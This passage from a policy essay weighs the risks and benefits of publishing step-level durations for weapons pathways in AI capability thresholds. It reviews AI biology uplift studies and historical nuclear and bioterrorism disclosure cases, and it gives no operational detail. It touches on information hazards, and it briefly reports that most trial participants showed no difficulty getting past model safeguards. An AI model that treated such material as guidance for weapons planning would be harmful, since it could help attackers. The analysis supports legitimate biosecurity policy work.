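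Murray and colleagues argue that publishing specific numbers lets experts "pinpoint exactly where they disagree" and refine the estimates together, which they can't do with qualitative assessments alone. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), adds that a prediction of "significantly" more harm is hard to prove wrong. If a model predicts ten times the damage and none appears, someone has to find the faulty assumption.

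In the ransomware results, human experts predicted a much larger increase in total risk than the simulated experts did, in places more than ten times as large. The breakdown shows that they disagreed about quantities, such as the number of attackers, where the simulated experts' figures were up to 70% lower. Their estimates of the chances of success were within 6% of each other on average. A reader who saw only the totals might wrongly suppose that the two groups had different views of how attacks work. The breakdown also exposed some odd answers. One person's estimate with AI was a third of the baseline without it, possibly because they had overlooked the baseline.

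This argument supports breaking estimates into parts, but it supports publishing them only indirectly, because the nine experts talked in private. Murray and colleagues hope that publication will bring in more critics, but they don't test whether it does, and they advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet. Their steps also carry probabilities, not durations. They use human time mainly to rank the tasks in two AI benchmarks. They rank one benchmark's tasks by how long the fastest human team took, and the other's by combining four rankings, one of which comes from an AI model's estimates of how long a person would need. They warn that even a measured time can be long because the task is tedious, as with an organ that has 2,000 easy pipes.

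There is some direct evidence that outsiders find problems when they have the figures. Anthropic described a public test of virology knowledge as saturated because its models had passed the experts' average of 22.1%. Ho and Berg thought this was probably a mistake, since the best score on record was 43.8%, far from perfect. Anthropic may have meant only that the test could no longer rule out danger, in which case the dispute is partly about the meaning of "saturated", but it could not have happened without the published scores. In a smaller discrepancy, GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, the web summary of Righetti's report, attributes a rise from 0.1% to 0.6% to the author, but the report gives those figures as the reviewers' medians.

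The 2026 *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examines Anthropic's finding that the model probably couldn't replace the expertise needed for a novel chemical or biological weapon. The reviewers agreed with the finding. But Anthropic had published how long people could spend on one biology task and how much computing the model could use. The reviewers worked out from these figures that the people had considerably more resources, so the model's score may understate its ability. Publishing the human time limit for one proxy task was enough to let the reviewers raise a specific, fixable objection. In software, where METR's data are open, ErnestScribbler and Fithian went further and re-estimated the results.

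### Forecasting when safeguards will be needed

A pathway's total duration allows only a loose forecast of when AI models will be able to complete its longest step. If the pathway has n steps and takes T hours, the longest step takes between T/n and T hours. Even with an exact prediction of AI progress, the forecast date is uncertain by log2(n) doublings of the task length models can handle. With five steps and a doubling every four months, that is more than nine months.

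If models now have a 40-hour horizon, they would reach the town organ's total of 254 hours in nearly eleven months. If the five steps were equal, they would reach the length of the longest step in only six weeks. A regulator who had prepared for the later date would be badly unprepared for the earlier one. Knowing that the longest step takes 200 hours narrows the forecast to about nine months, subject to the doubts about the horizon and the doubling time.

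The regulator doesn't need the table for this, however, because an evaluator could publish just the date. A reader who knows the current horizon and the assumed doubling time could still work backward from the date to the duration. Nine months is about 2.3 doublings, and 40 hours doubled 2.3 times is about 200 hours. But they wouldn't learn which step takes 200 hours. A critic wouldn't either, so they would have to wait and see whether the forecast held up before they could judge the estimate.

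Murray and colleagues forecast risk another way, without durations. Their models link harm to scores on two public benchmarks, so a reader can look up the estimated risk for today's systems and for a future system that solves every task. As new scores come out, the same models give new estimates. The weakness is that the link between score and harm rests on expert judgement about systems that don't exist yet. In the ransomware study, the experts' estimates of quantities varied more as the benchmark tasks got harder.

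### Spending on defence

Deciding how much to spend requires different figures from deciding where to spend it. A government considering whether to put more money into vaccines or disease surveillance can work from an estimate of total expected harm, but a total of working hours wouldn't help. Righetti suggests that the increase he estimates would move this kind of attack into a more concerning category in frameworks like the UK's National Risk Register.

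Defenders need a breakdown by step to decide where to spend. In the companion paper on method, Murray and colleagues list finding the bottleneck in a type of attack, and putting defensive resources there, among the main uses of their approach. The results for cybersecurity suggest that AI helps attackers more with three of the fourteen tactics than with the other eleven, and a company's security team can change its priorities in response within days. There are far too many such teams to brief privately, so publication is much more valuable here than it would be if only a handful of organisations could act.

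Even so, publishing the durations may not help defenders more than it helps attackers. Murray and colleagues left defenders' responses out of their models because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster. The case for publishing is even weaker in biology, where private warnings may reach everyone who can guard a step and a new physical safeguard may take years to put in place.

Hours may not be the best guide to where defenders should spend money, either. The methodology paper describes a framework by Rodriguez and colleagues in which a bottleneck is any step that takes at least 10% of an attack's resources. If hours are the only resource counted, the town organ has two bottlenecks, the bellows (16%) and the voicing (79%). Murray and colleagues prefer to use each step's chance of success, because a single measure of resources has to combine time, money and knowledge. A defender who wants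 to stop an attack will mostly care where attackers are likely to fail. Duration matters more to a defender who hopes to catch attackers at work, since a long step gives investigators more time.

### Checking in private

The usual reply to the case for publication is that government experts can check the estimates in private. They are better placed than any outsider to do some of this checking. Anthropic says governments have "differentiated knowledge" of what threat actors plan and intend, and credits the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute with useful insights from testing its models before release. Officials with the right clearance may also be able to read the records of old weapons programmes.

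Developers also show outside testers material that they withhold from the public. Anthropic leaves some thresholds and results for these weapons out of its system card, but says it shares the complete assessment with its outside testers. The US National Nuclear Security Administration evaluates the models for nuclear risks and gives Anthropic only high-level metrics and guidance, so even the developer doesn't see everything. Anthropic doesn't publish the results of these evaluations.

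This reply is strong if the aim is to get the estimates right. One specialist who has read the real records is probably more useful than a hundred readers who have only opinions, and the ransomware study shows that a small panel can find where its members disagree. But the public still has to trust that somebody checked the right thing. In its account of the Claude Opus 4 trial, Anthropic doesn't say whether any outside tester examined where the multiple of five came from. The *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* reports that the company gave a near-final version to outside reviewers for several other risks but disclosed no independent assessment of chemical and biological ones. There may have been such an assessment, and an attestation would at least settle whether there was.

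Private checking also does little to make a developer act on criticism. Anthropic describes its work with the two government institutes as voluntary. An official who thinks a threshold is too high can tell the company, but if the company disagrees, the public may never hear of it. Ho and Berg point out that developers have an incentive to test or report too little, because safeguards cause friction. They would trust outside evaluators more for this reason, but those evaluators often lack access to the newest models before release.

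Secrecy also makes it harder to compare companies. Ho and Berg found that, apart from public benchmarks, it is rare to know how one company's model would do on another's test. A government institute that tests several companies' models could compare them itself, but legislators, rival developers and researchers in countries without such an institute couldn't. Giving the durations to selected outside experts would let more people check them, but if those experts weren't allowed to disclose the figures, they could say that a threshold was wrong without being able to show anyone else why.

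## What happened when comparable figures were published in the past?

Nuclear inspectors, a weapons laboratory, a scientific journal and a US government department have each had to decide how much to reveal about building a weapon or carrying out an attack. The closest match to a table of step-level durations is in a public glossary from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

### A table that sets the inspectors' calendar

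The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that governments aren't diverting material into weapons. Its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines an "acquisition path" as a sequence of steps a state could follow to get enough suitable material for one weapon. This is effectively a weapons pathway, although it stops short of a finished bomb. The glossary also gives "conversion times", estimates of how long a state would need to turn nuclear material into the metal components of a weapon. These are broad ranges, from days for material that is nearly in its final form to weeks or months for other forms.

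These figures are elapsed times because an inspector needs to know how long there is to notice missing material. If a state could finish the components in weeks, a yearly visit would come too late. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, traces the agency's detection goals to technical advisers who proposed them in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning inspections. The goals he quotes are one month for material directly usable in a weapon, three months if that material is still in irradiated fuel, and a year for material that needs further processing.

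Cochran then compared the conversion times with the agency's detection goals, as critics of AI thresholds would like to do with those thresholds, and found that they didn't fit. The agency estimated that a state could turn the most dangerous material into components in days, yet allowed itself a month to detect the loss. Anyone could raise this objection from the two published numbers, without a security clearance. Cochran accepted the estimate of days as reasonable but called the upper end of another range too generous. He also argued that even a month was too short for diplomats to stop a determined state.

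But the critique doesn't seem to have changed the table. The ranges in the 2022 glossary are the same as those Cochran quoted in 2005, and teaching slides from Nuclear Policy 101 (2025) still list them beside his estimates. Cochran also reported that limited resources and resistance from member countries kept inspections less frequent than the agency's own goals required. In *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows*, Roberts looked at the four most prominent recent cases of illicit nuclear activity. The agency appeared to meet its timeliness goals in all four, but it detected violations only in North Korea. Publishing the figures let outsiders show that the goals were inadequate, but gave them no power to change the goals.

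The glossary contains no argument for publishing the conversion times, but one is easy to make. Someone who learns a conversion time still has no nuclear material, and inspectors track the material in civilian use. The few actors who could exploit the figure are states with their own specialists, the kind of attacker that Lewis and colleagues think has little to learn from publication. Inspectors also use the figure directly to schedule their visits, and the governments that admit them can reasonably ask why they come so often.

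The IAEA's definition also limits what an attacker can learn. It assumes that the state already has every facility it needs, has tested the processes, and has built and tested the weapon's non-nuclear parts. The estimate excludes the time needed for transport and final assembly. For the town organ, the equivalent would be a single row giving the days needed to put the pipes back after all the other work was done, which would teach the volunteers nothing about the voicing.

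The agency is less open about individual countries. It analyses the plausible paths for each one and uses the results to design an inspection approach, which it sets out in an internal document. Its practice is therefore a precedent for publishing a generic, deliberately incomplete figure, but a much weaker one for publishing a full breakdown by step. The precedent is weaker still for biological weapons, because the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate that would use the durations to schedule inspections.

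### One number, two meanings

The most widely quoted duration in arms control is Iran's "breakout time". The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) uses "breakout" to mean producing enough weapons-grade uranium for one weapon. Breakout time therefore covers one stage of a longer pathway, and it has been very important politically. Critics of the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran complained that it achieved "only" a 12-month breakout time for its first decade, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program*.

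The Arms Control Association understands why policymakers like breakout time as a measure of how long they would have to intervene, but objects that people argue about the number without agreeing on what it covers or assumes. It measures how quickly a country could produce enough material for a bomb, and leaves out both the work of turning that material into a weapon and whether the country intends to build one. Crisis Group, which studies conflicts and how to prevent them, adds that one bomb doesn't make a deterrent. If Iran wanted enough material for two bombs so that it could test one, the estimate would double, and for a small arsenal it would be several times longer. Crisis Group also disputes the assumption that a breakout is Iran's most likely route to a weapon.

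News reports in May 2026 showed how easily such figures can be mislabelled. Reuters' *War fails to cripple Iran's nuclear capability* (2026) reported US intelligence estimates of how long Iran would need to build a nuclear weapon. Bulin's *Iran's ability to create nuclear weapons has not diminished, even despite war* gives the figures from that reporting as three to six months before the Israeli and US strikes of June 2025 and about nine months to a year afterwards, with no change after the war that began in February 2026. Israel National News' *US report* gave the same nine months to a year but called it "breakout time". A reader who compared that with the agreement's 12 months might conclude that Iran was at most slightly closer to a bomb than under the agreement. The two figures can't be meaningfully compared, because the US estimate covers building a whole weapon and the agreement's 12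 months covers only producing the material for one.

People with the same evidence can produce different figures. CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement* reports that US and Israeli analysts drew different conclusions from shared intelligence before the 2025 strikes because they differed in their assumptions, military doctrines and tolerance for risk. Analysts have had less evidence since then. The Congressional Research Service calls the strikes' effect on Iran's enrichment programme unclear, because the IAEA withdrew its inspectors in June 2025 and they haven't been able to examine the damaged sites. A duration used in an AI threshold therefore needs a stated start, a stated end and a list of assumptions, or outsiders will argue about different things.

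Iran's nuclear programme, like other state programmes, probably learns very little from published estimates. One US breakout estimate reflected what Iran had learned from running more sophisticated centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, so the analysts were learning from Iran's progress. A small group reading a table of duration estimates for a biological pathway would instead be learning from the analysts.

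### Three physicists and a missing bibliography

The Nth Country Experiment is a rare case in which researchers used real people to measure how long a step toward a weapon takes. In 1964, a US nuclear weapons laboratory in Livermore, California, set out to learn whether a few capable physicists could design a nuclear weapon from public sources alone. The National Security Archive (2025), which collects and publishes declassified US records, describes the experiment based on the surviving reports.

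Livermore chose two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. A third, Robert Selden, joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They could use any open literature and get unclassified technical help, including computer calculations, but had to avoid secret information. They had to communicate with the supervising committee in writing because the laboratory's managers worried that a raised eyebrow from someone who knew the answer would give it away.

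The laboratory had planned for one year, the length of the physicists' appointments. The physicists finished their final draft in December 1966, after nearly three calendar years and about three person-years of work. A hypothetical test followed in April 1967. Dobson later recalled hearing from the laboratory that the weapon would have made "a pretty impressive bang".

At first the government let officials say only that the physicists had used unclassified sources and succeeded. It released a redacted summary report in the 1990s and later a more heavily redacted account of the briefings that followed. These documents show the rules, the people involved and the total duration, but Department of Energy reviewers removed most of the design, the conclusions about whether it was practical, and the entire bibliography, even though the physicists had been allowed to use only public literature.

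Cutting the bibliography makes sense if the worry is attention hazard. Over three years, the physicists had learned, among other things, which public papers were worth reading, and the bibliography would have given anyone that knowledge. The government in effect withheld the breakdown of the work but released its total duration, which doesn't identify a useful paper or a difficult step.

Publishing the total can still do some harm. The physicists thought that knowing a bomb could be built was one of their advantages over the wartime scientists at Los Alamos. An announcement that three newcomers had designed one gives the next team some of the same encouragement, which is an idea hazard in Bostrom's terms. The danger is limited because a design is useless without nuclear material, and the National Security Archive calls access to that material the most significant barrier to the spread of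 nuclear weapons. Publishing an encouraging total would be riskier for a pathway without such a barrier.

The duration is also easy to misuse. When an official at one of the briefings asked whether any three physicists could have succeeded, James Frank of Livermore suggested that they couldn't. The laboratory was selective, and he put the three in the top quartile of American physicists with doctorates. Quoting "three person-years" without mentioning their ability would make the job look easier than it would be for an ordinary team.

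### The milk paper

In 2005 Lawrence Wein and Yifan Liu of Stanford University modelled a terrorist poisoning of the US milk supply to calculate possible casualties and examine which countermeasures would help. Like a table of step durations, their paper could be useful to both defenders and attackers, though it didn't estimate how long an attacker would need for each step.

*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* had accepted the paper when the US Department of Health and Human Services asked it not to publish, warning that the paper contained a "road map for terrorists", according to *Censoring Science Won't Make Us Any Safer*, a commentary from CISAC, Stanford's centre for international security. The Scientist's *PNAS publishes bioterror paper after all* reported that the journal held the paper for four weeks and published it on 28 June. The journal made no substantive changes.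 A spokesman for the assistant secretary responsible said that he respected the decision but disagreed with it, according to *Bioterror paper gets online* (Check, 2005).

Bruce Alberts, then president of the National Academy of Sciences, defended the decision to publish in an editorial, *Modeling attacks on the food supply* (Alberts, 2005), which placed the paper within a wider question about what belongs in the open scientific literature. CBS News reported that he found nothing in the paper important to a terrorist that wasn't already available to anyone with access to the web. He also argued that publishing analyses of terrorism can make the country safer. Wein told Check that he supported publication because he saw no sign of the food industry or the government starting to take deliberate attacks seriously, and publication could help the public put pressure on policymakers who were slow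 to act.

Alberts's first reason does not establish how much a terrorist would gain from having the public information assembled and checked, and neither he nor the department could easily have shown this.

The Institute of Medicine's *Bioterrorism and the Food Supply* (2006) collects responses to the dispute. In one, Clay Detlefsen of the International Dairy Foods Association said the paper should not have appeared in that form. He said the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had raised the scenario with the industry in 2002 and companies had been working on it since. Dairies had adopted new standards for sealing tankers, restricted access to their plants and started screening employees, mostly without telling anyone. Wein's complaint that nothing was happening was therefore at least partly wrong, but he had little way of knowing that.

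Detlefsen also said that one of Wein's assumptions about milk processing conflicted with 1950s research on milk and with more recent work. He added, "in fairness to Wein", that neither study was publicly available, so secrecy had contributed to the error. Milton Leitenberg, a biosecurity scholar at the University of Maryland, found problems in the mathematics and in several assumptions about what terrorists could do, and called the uncertainty in the estimates extraordinary.

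Of these cases, this one offers the best evidence that publication exposes mistakes. People with specialist knowledge read the model and named particular assumptions they thought were wrong. But the corrections don't seem to have spread as widely as the scare. Detlefsen counted coverage in more than 500 newspapers, while the Institute of Medicine noted that the paper's doubtful validity had received considerably less attention than the threat it might pose to national security. The department's request to hold back the paper probably made this worse, because a government attempt to stop a scientific paper is a better news story than the paper alone. Holding it back couldn't have kept the idea quiet anyway, since Wein had already described the scenario in the *New York Times* in May.

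It is hard to show that publication improved the defences. Several of the measures Detlefsen described were responses to the 2002 discussions. David Acheson of the FDA used the controversy to explain how the agency assessed vulnerabilities, issued guidance and trained people, but that programme was broader than one paper. No known attack has followed the paper's scenario, but this is weak evidence that publishing was safe, because such attacks are so rare that a paper could double the risk without one occurring for decades.

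The dispute did expose a gap in how journals reviewed such papers. Many journals had agreed in 2003 to give papers like this one a special security review, and *Proceedings* had carried one out. Elisa Harris, a security analyst at the University of Maryland, told Check that the episode proved the agreement was not enough and that editors needed real guidelines. Alberts suggested the paper as a case study for a new federal advisory board on biosecurity, which was due to meet for the first time two days after publication. The board later had to deal with the H5N1 influenza papers.

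### A risk assessment checked behind closed doors

The US Department of Homeland Security kept its own estimates more private. In 2006 it completed a computer model of the risk from 28 biological agents. The model was an event tree, which splits an attack into stages and gives each possible outcome a probability. The first stage was how often a group would start an attack, and stage 16 was whether it would attack again. Like the cybersecurity models of Murray and colleagues, the tree used probabilities instead of durations. The department used it to group the agents by risk, so that officials could decide where to spend money on defence.

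The Department of Homeland Security also asked the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, for an independent review of its bioterrorism risk model. The resulting book, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), reported errors in the model's mathematics and statistics, and more detail than the available data could support. It recommended that nobody use the model for decisions until the department had corrected these problems.

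One of the reviewers' complaints was that the department had "normalised" its results, which means that it divided every risk by an undisclosed constant and reported only the relative values. They objected that this made it impossible to reproduce a result or check it independently. Decision-makers also couldn't tell whether the top risk was large or tiny.

Normalising the town organ's hours in the same way would be a poor compromise. Dividing every step by the longest would make the voicing 1, the bellows 0.2 and the survey 0.01. An attacker could still see where most of the effort goes, which is the most useful part for them. But the ratios wouldn't show whether the voicing takes 20 hours or 2,000, which a critic most needs to know to compare it with any model's time horizon.

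The National Research Council asked for a high level of transparency, with a full mathematical description, the sources of all input data and documentation "sufficient for scientific peer review". A department could meet this standard by showing everything to reviewers with security clearance. The recommendation strongly supports letting outsiders check the estimates, but not necessarily publishing them online.

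The reviewers' other main objection was that the department had treated terrorists' decisions as random events, a method that suits natural disasters. Terrorists watch a country's defences and change their plans, so the reviewers wanted the model to calculate the attacker's best choice given what the attacker could see. Attackers can also see published risk estimates and may change their plans in response. Similarly, if readers of the town organ's table respond by hiring a voicer, any earlier estimate of how often volunteers fail at the voicing is out of date.

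The review partly succeeded as a test of private checking. The committee first advised the department in 2006, after a two-day meeting. It later received the full report and held further meetings, which significantly changed its overall assessment and showed that the first briefing had not been enough. The committee could then publish a detailed critique while the department controlled the sensitive material, which is how a good attestation would work.

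The process was slow. According to its technical reply, the Department of Homeland Security (2008) received the draft for a security review in January and expected publication on 26 September, more than eight months later. The department had agreed with the committee's interim recommendations in 2006, but by May 2007 the committee had learned of no progress that would resolve them. When the final critique appeared, the department promised to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations, but it would decide which ones qualified.

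### Does published difficulty attract attackers or deter them?

None of these cases shows what an attacker did after reading the figures. The most direct evidence that public statements can attract attackers is an April 1999 message from al-Qaeda's Ayman al-Zawahiri, later its leader, to the head of its military committee. A journalist found it on a computer he had bought in Kabul, and the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* quotes it. Al-Zawahiri wrote that his side had noticed biological and chemical weapons only after "the enemy drew our attention to them" with its frequent warnings about how easy they were to make. The two men started a programme the following month.

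Al-Zawahiri was describing an attention hazard that had affected him, but it isn't clear how much the warnings mattered. The Combating Terrorism Center suggests that he may have been thinking of a 1997 television appearance in which the US defence secretary, William Cohen, held up a bag of sugar to show how little of a biological agent could devastate Washington. Former CIA director George Tenet instead traced al-Qaeda's interest to the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Harmouch (2026) traces it to a longstanding ambition and describes leaders who regarded getting such weapons as an obligation. Osama bin Laden had called acquiring them a religious duty in 1998, before al-Zawahiri wrote his message.

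These accounts are compatible if the ambition came first and the warnings influenced which weapons the group considered. Research on copycat crime is consistent with this. The criminologist Ray Surette, whose work Detlefsen cites in the Institute of Medicine volume, argues that media coverage affects criminals' techniques more than their desire to commit crimes. A duration table could change what an existing terrorist group decides to try, but it probably would not turn a peaceful reader into a terrorist.

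The warnings had also misled al-Zawahiri by emphasising how easy the weapons were to make. The programme began with a budget of only $2,000 to $4,000, and it had produced no known weapon when the US-led invasion of Afghanistan forced al-Qaeda to abandon its laboratory in 2001. Accurate estimates of the work involved might have persuaded him not to start, but they might equally have persuaded him to ask for a realistic budget.

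Aum Shinrikyo, which ran the largest known biological weapons programme of any non-state group, is the main case of a group that misjudged the difficulty. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011) is the fullest study of the programme. Bleek worked on the early stages of that study, and his *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* draws on it and on its interviews with key members of the cult, some of them on death row. Aum had millions of dollars and a few members with relevant training, but its biological attacks apparently harmed nobody. Bleek attributes this as much to the cult's bungling as to the inherent difficulty of the work.

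Difficulty didn't deter Aum even when its members experienced it directly. They dismantled their facilities in 1990 because they feared a police raid, began again in 1992, and kept trying after further failures. Aum's leader, Shoko Asahara, eventually concluded that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time. He might also have dismissed a published table showing that a step takes hundreds of hours. Such a table could have deterred him only if he trusted it, in which case it would also have been more useful to him for planning.

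If Asahara had believed an accurate estimate at the start, the result might have been worse. The cult pursued chemical weapons alongside biological ones and eventually used them as a substitute, and its chemical attacks killed people. If the estimate had put Aum off biological weapons, the cult could have moved money and people to the chemical programme years earlier. An evaluator who hopes that publishing a discouraging figure will deter attackers therefore has to consider what they would do instead.

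The evidence on both sides is very thin. It consists mainly of one message from al-Qaeda and interviews with members of one cult, Aum, many years after the events. Bleek warns against generalising from a case as strange as Aum, and neither group is known to have seen anything like a table of step durations. The record probably also understates deterrence, because investigators find documents and witnesses when a group tries to build a weapon, but a group that reads a discouraging estimate and gives up may leave no trace.

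The limited evidence gives more reason to worry about public claims that a weapon is easy to make than about claims that it is hard. But a duration table usually contains both, so evaluators have no simple rule for what to publish. The short estimates resemble the warnings that caught al-Zawahiri's attention, while the long ones might discourage readers or show them where to find help. Publishing only the long estimates would remove some of the encouragement but would also identify the bottleneck.

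## What do AI developers and evaluators publish now?

Four studies published between 2024 and 2026 timed people working on biology tasks related to weapons risk. None measured how long a skilled person would take to carry out a real step toward a weapon, but each published something a hurried reader could mistake for that measurement.

The oldest of these four studies, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), tested whether GPT-4 helped people find and write up dangerous information. Zhang and colleagues gave novices harder computer-based problems and much more time. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues tested AI agents on three computer tasks and paid biologists to try the same ones. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial, run by the research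 organisation Active Site, in which novices worked in a real laboratory.

| Study | People timed | Time published | What the time covers | What readers learn about the tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 50 experts, 50 students | 20–30 minutes a task on average | Researching and writing an answer | Names of five stages and one sample task |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Limits of 1.5 to 13 hours | The most time allowed | General descriptions, no operational detail |
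| Liu and colleagues | Biologists who can program | 175 hours in total, with a limit of five hours a task | Work at a computer, successful or not | Descriptions, with one prompt left out |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Dates of success over eight weeks | Elapsed time on harmless stand-in tasks | Task and step names, pass marks, analysis code |

### Half an hour of writing

The experts in OpenAI's study had PhDs in biology and professional laboratory experience, and the students had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. Each participant did five research tasks, one for each stage in OpenAI's breakdown of making and using a biological weapon. Biosecurity specialists at Gryphon Scientific wrote the tasks and graded the answers for accuracy, completeness and innovation. OpenAI also measured how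 long each task took and how difficult participants found it.

GPT-4 saved no time. It raised accuracy by 0.88 points out of ten for the experts and 0.25 for the students, but these differences could have been due to chance. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but the study is still a good guide to what "time taken" means in research of this kind.

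The recorded times measure how long people took to look things up and write an answer. Suppose an organ builder writes instructions for each of the five steps in restoring an organ. Each set might take half an hour to write, whether the step itself takes 4 hours (mending the keyboard) or 200 hours (voicing the pipes). Someone who mistook writing time for working time would think all five steps were equally long and the whole restoration took an afternoon. OpenAI explains in its list of limitations that the tasks tested access to information and not physical work.

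The experts spent a median of 3.03 hours on the whole session, and the students spent 3.16. OpenAI warns against comparing the two groups closely, because its students were more experienced than it had planned. Even so, at a laboratory bench, people with PhDs and professional experience would probably be more than 4% faster than students.

Timings like these are of very little use to an attacker, or to a critic who wants to check a capability threshold. OpenAI could publish them at almost no risk. It withheld the task list and grading rubrics, which were much more sensitive because a rubric that awards points for every key step and necessary detail is close to a set of instructions. It did publish one sample task with a few of the scoring criteria.

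OpenAI also worried about what the participants would learn. Each task concerned a different biological agent and process, so that nobody could combine the five answers into a plan for one weapon. Participants passed a criminal background check and signed a confidentiality agreement, and the experts gave up their phones. Information hazards were also one reason the company kept the study small, since every repetition would expose more people to the material. The small sample made it harder to detect anything except a very large effect.

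OpenAI published details that were more informative than the times in minutes. It also reported accuracy for each stage, with and without the model, and gave a general opinion about what is more likely than information to be the bottleneck. Such an opinion can direct an attacker's attention without including any numbers. An evaluator who removes the durations from a document but leaves such opinions in hasn't removed much of the hazard.

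### Time limits in place of durations

The 13 hours in the study by Zhang and colleagues was the time limit for the longest of eight sets of problems, and it covered a reading period and six timed parts. Four other sets had a limit of an hour and a half per task, and the remaining three had limits of between four and six hours. Such limits depend partly on budgets and participants' patience, so they are poor evidence of how long the work takes.

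Published time limits can help a critic. Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI models outscored experts on three of the four question sets that had expert results. On two of these, the novices had up to 90 minutes per question, while the experts had 15 to 30. Novices without AI also had 90 minutes and did far worse, so the extra time doesn't explain why the models helped. But it may explain part of the lead that novices with AI had over the experts. Readers can raise this objection only because the paper gives both limits.

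Zhang and colleagues also asked participants to record their best answer so far at regular intervals. Novices with AI kept improving on most of the sets, while the scores of those without it hardly moved. Scores tracked this way show whether more hours would have helped, which is useful to know about AI assistance and doesn't require anyone to say how long a step toward a weapon would take.

In their impact statement, the researchers class their main finding as an attention hazard because readers learn from it that a lack of expertise is less of an obstacle than it used to be. They published anyway on a principle they call "informed openness", arguing that hiding the evidence would obscure a quickly changing risk and slow the development of safeguards. They left out operational detail and reported mostly aggregated results.

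This is a good argument for publishing the overall finding, which developers and governments can act on. It is harder to apply to another of the paper's results, that 89.6% of the participants who had AI models gave no indication of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. Some of them may have had trouble and not mentioned it. For a person wondering whether to ask a public model for help, that percentage is probably more encouraging than anything in a list of time limits. It is also the result that most clearly showed developers what to fix.

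Liu and colleagues come closest to publishing a breakdown that would let outsiders check a threshold. They argue that a good set of tests should follow the individual steps of a pathway, so that the results can be combined to estimate whether a model could complete all of it, and should include precisely specified human results for comparison. Their own three tasks correspond to three such steps, but they report the human results as scores, and the only times they give are the total and the limit.

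Each biologist had a PhD or equivalent industry experience, and at least two years of Python programming. They received $200 per completed task and could not use AI. Their average scores ranged from 20% to 33%, and every model beat the median expert on every task it did not refuse.

The 175 hours measure how much human effort went into the comparison, not how long the tasks take. If six organ builders each spend five hours on a job that takes 200 and are then sent home, the evaluator can truthfully report 30 hours of expert work, but nobody could calculate the 200 from that figure. Statisticians call such records censored, because for each person who ran out of time, they show only that the job takes longer than the limit.

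Publishing each biologist's time wouldn't have solved this problem. The participants reported using most of their five hours, and Liu and colleagues suspect the participants could have done better. They had to write code for work that many biologists would do with specialised design tools, and some lost marks through programming errors. Feedback after the first task might also have led them to divide their time differently. An evaluator who wanted expert durations would need to let people use their usual tools and keep working until they succeeded, which would cost much more than $200 a task.

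Liu and colleagues acknowledge that publishing the benchmark carries an attention hazard. They say they reduced it by omitting the prompt for one of the three tasks, testing abilities that the public literature already documents, and measuring models' abilities without offering readers anything new. They judge that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk because major AI companies already use the tests before releasing models.

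The second of these precautions doesn't fit all three tasks. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers write that one of them has no published protocol, so they were sensible to leave out its prompt. But the paper still names the task and describes its purpose, so the omission hides the prompt's exact wording but not the idea.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The participants in Active Site's trial had little or no laboratory experience. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading AI models of mid-2025, with the models' safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks, they attended up to 39 four-hour sessions at a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They had five tasks that together model a longer procedure. Their only instruction was in safety and, before they were assigned to groups, in how to use AI models. The staff who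 assessed their results didn't know which group anyone was in.

Only four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. These numbers are too small to show much about whether AI helps people finish. The trial does show how hard it is to measure how long laboratory work takes, even when researchers control the building, equipment and schedule.

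Participants could work on several tasks at once and try each as often as they liked. The tasks also opened on different dates, and some required success in others. The day someone finished a task therefore reflected the timetable and their other work, as well as how long the task took. Hong and colleagues treat time to completion as a rough sign of how efficiently people worked overall, and warn against reading it as speed on a particular task.

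The other difficulty was that most people never finished. Suppose ten volunteers have eight weeks to voice a set of organ pipes, and only two succeed, one after five weeks and the other after seven. The average for those who succeeded is six weeks, which makes the job look much easier than it was. If the evaluator counts the other eight as having taken the full eight weeks, the average rises to 7.6. Hong and colleagues used this second method, called the restricted mean. It is a fair way to compare two groups over the same period, but it can't show how long the job takes, because the eight who failed might have needed one more week or several more years.

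By this measure, participants with AI succeeded at one task about six days sooner than those without it. The researchers found no significant difference in time for the other tasks or for the core sequence.

For each task, the paper plots the share of each group that had succeeded by each day. This is the most detailed timing in any of the four studies, but it records elapsed time for novices doing harmless work. To estimate human-expert time, a reader would need to know how many hours each person spent on each task and how much faster an expert would have been. Neither correction is likely to be small, given how much slower METR's outside contractors were than the people who maintained the code.

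Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and reported how many participants completed each one. At 21 of the 22 steps, more participants succeeded with AI than without it. In some ways, these counts are closer to what an attacker wants than durations are, because they show which steps stop novices and not just which ones take them a long time.

The researchers took several precautions that make this level of detail easier to defend. They chose harmless materials and made the tasks discontinuous, so the product of one couldn't be the starting point for the next. They also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. An advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risks and authorised publication. Two of the trial's funders each had a representative on the board. One of these funders was the Frontier Model Forum,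 an industry body whose members are AI developers.

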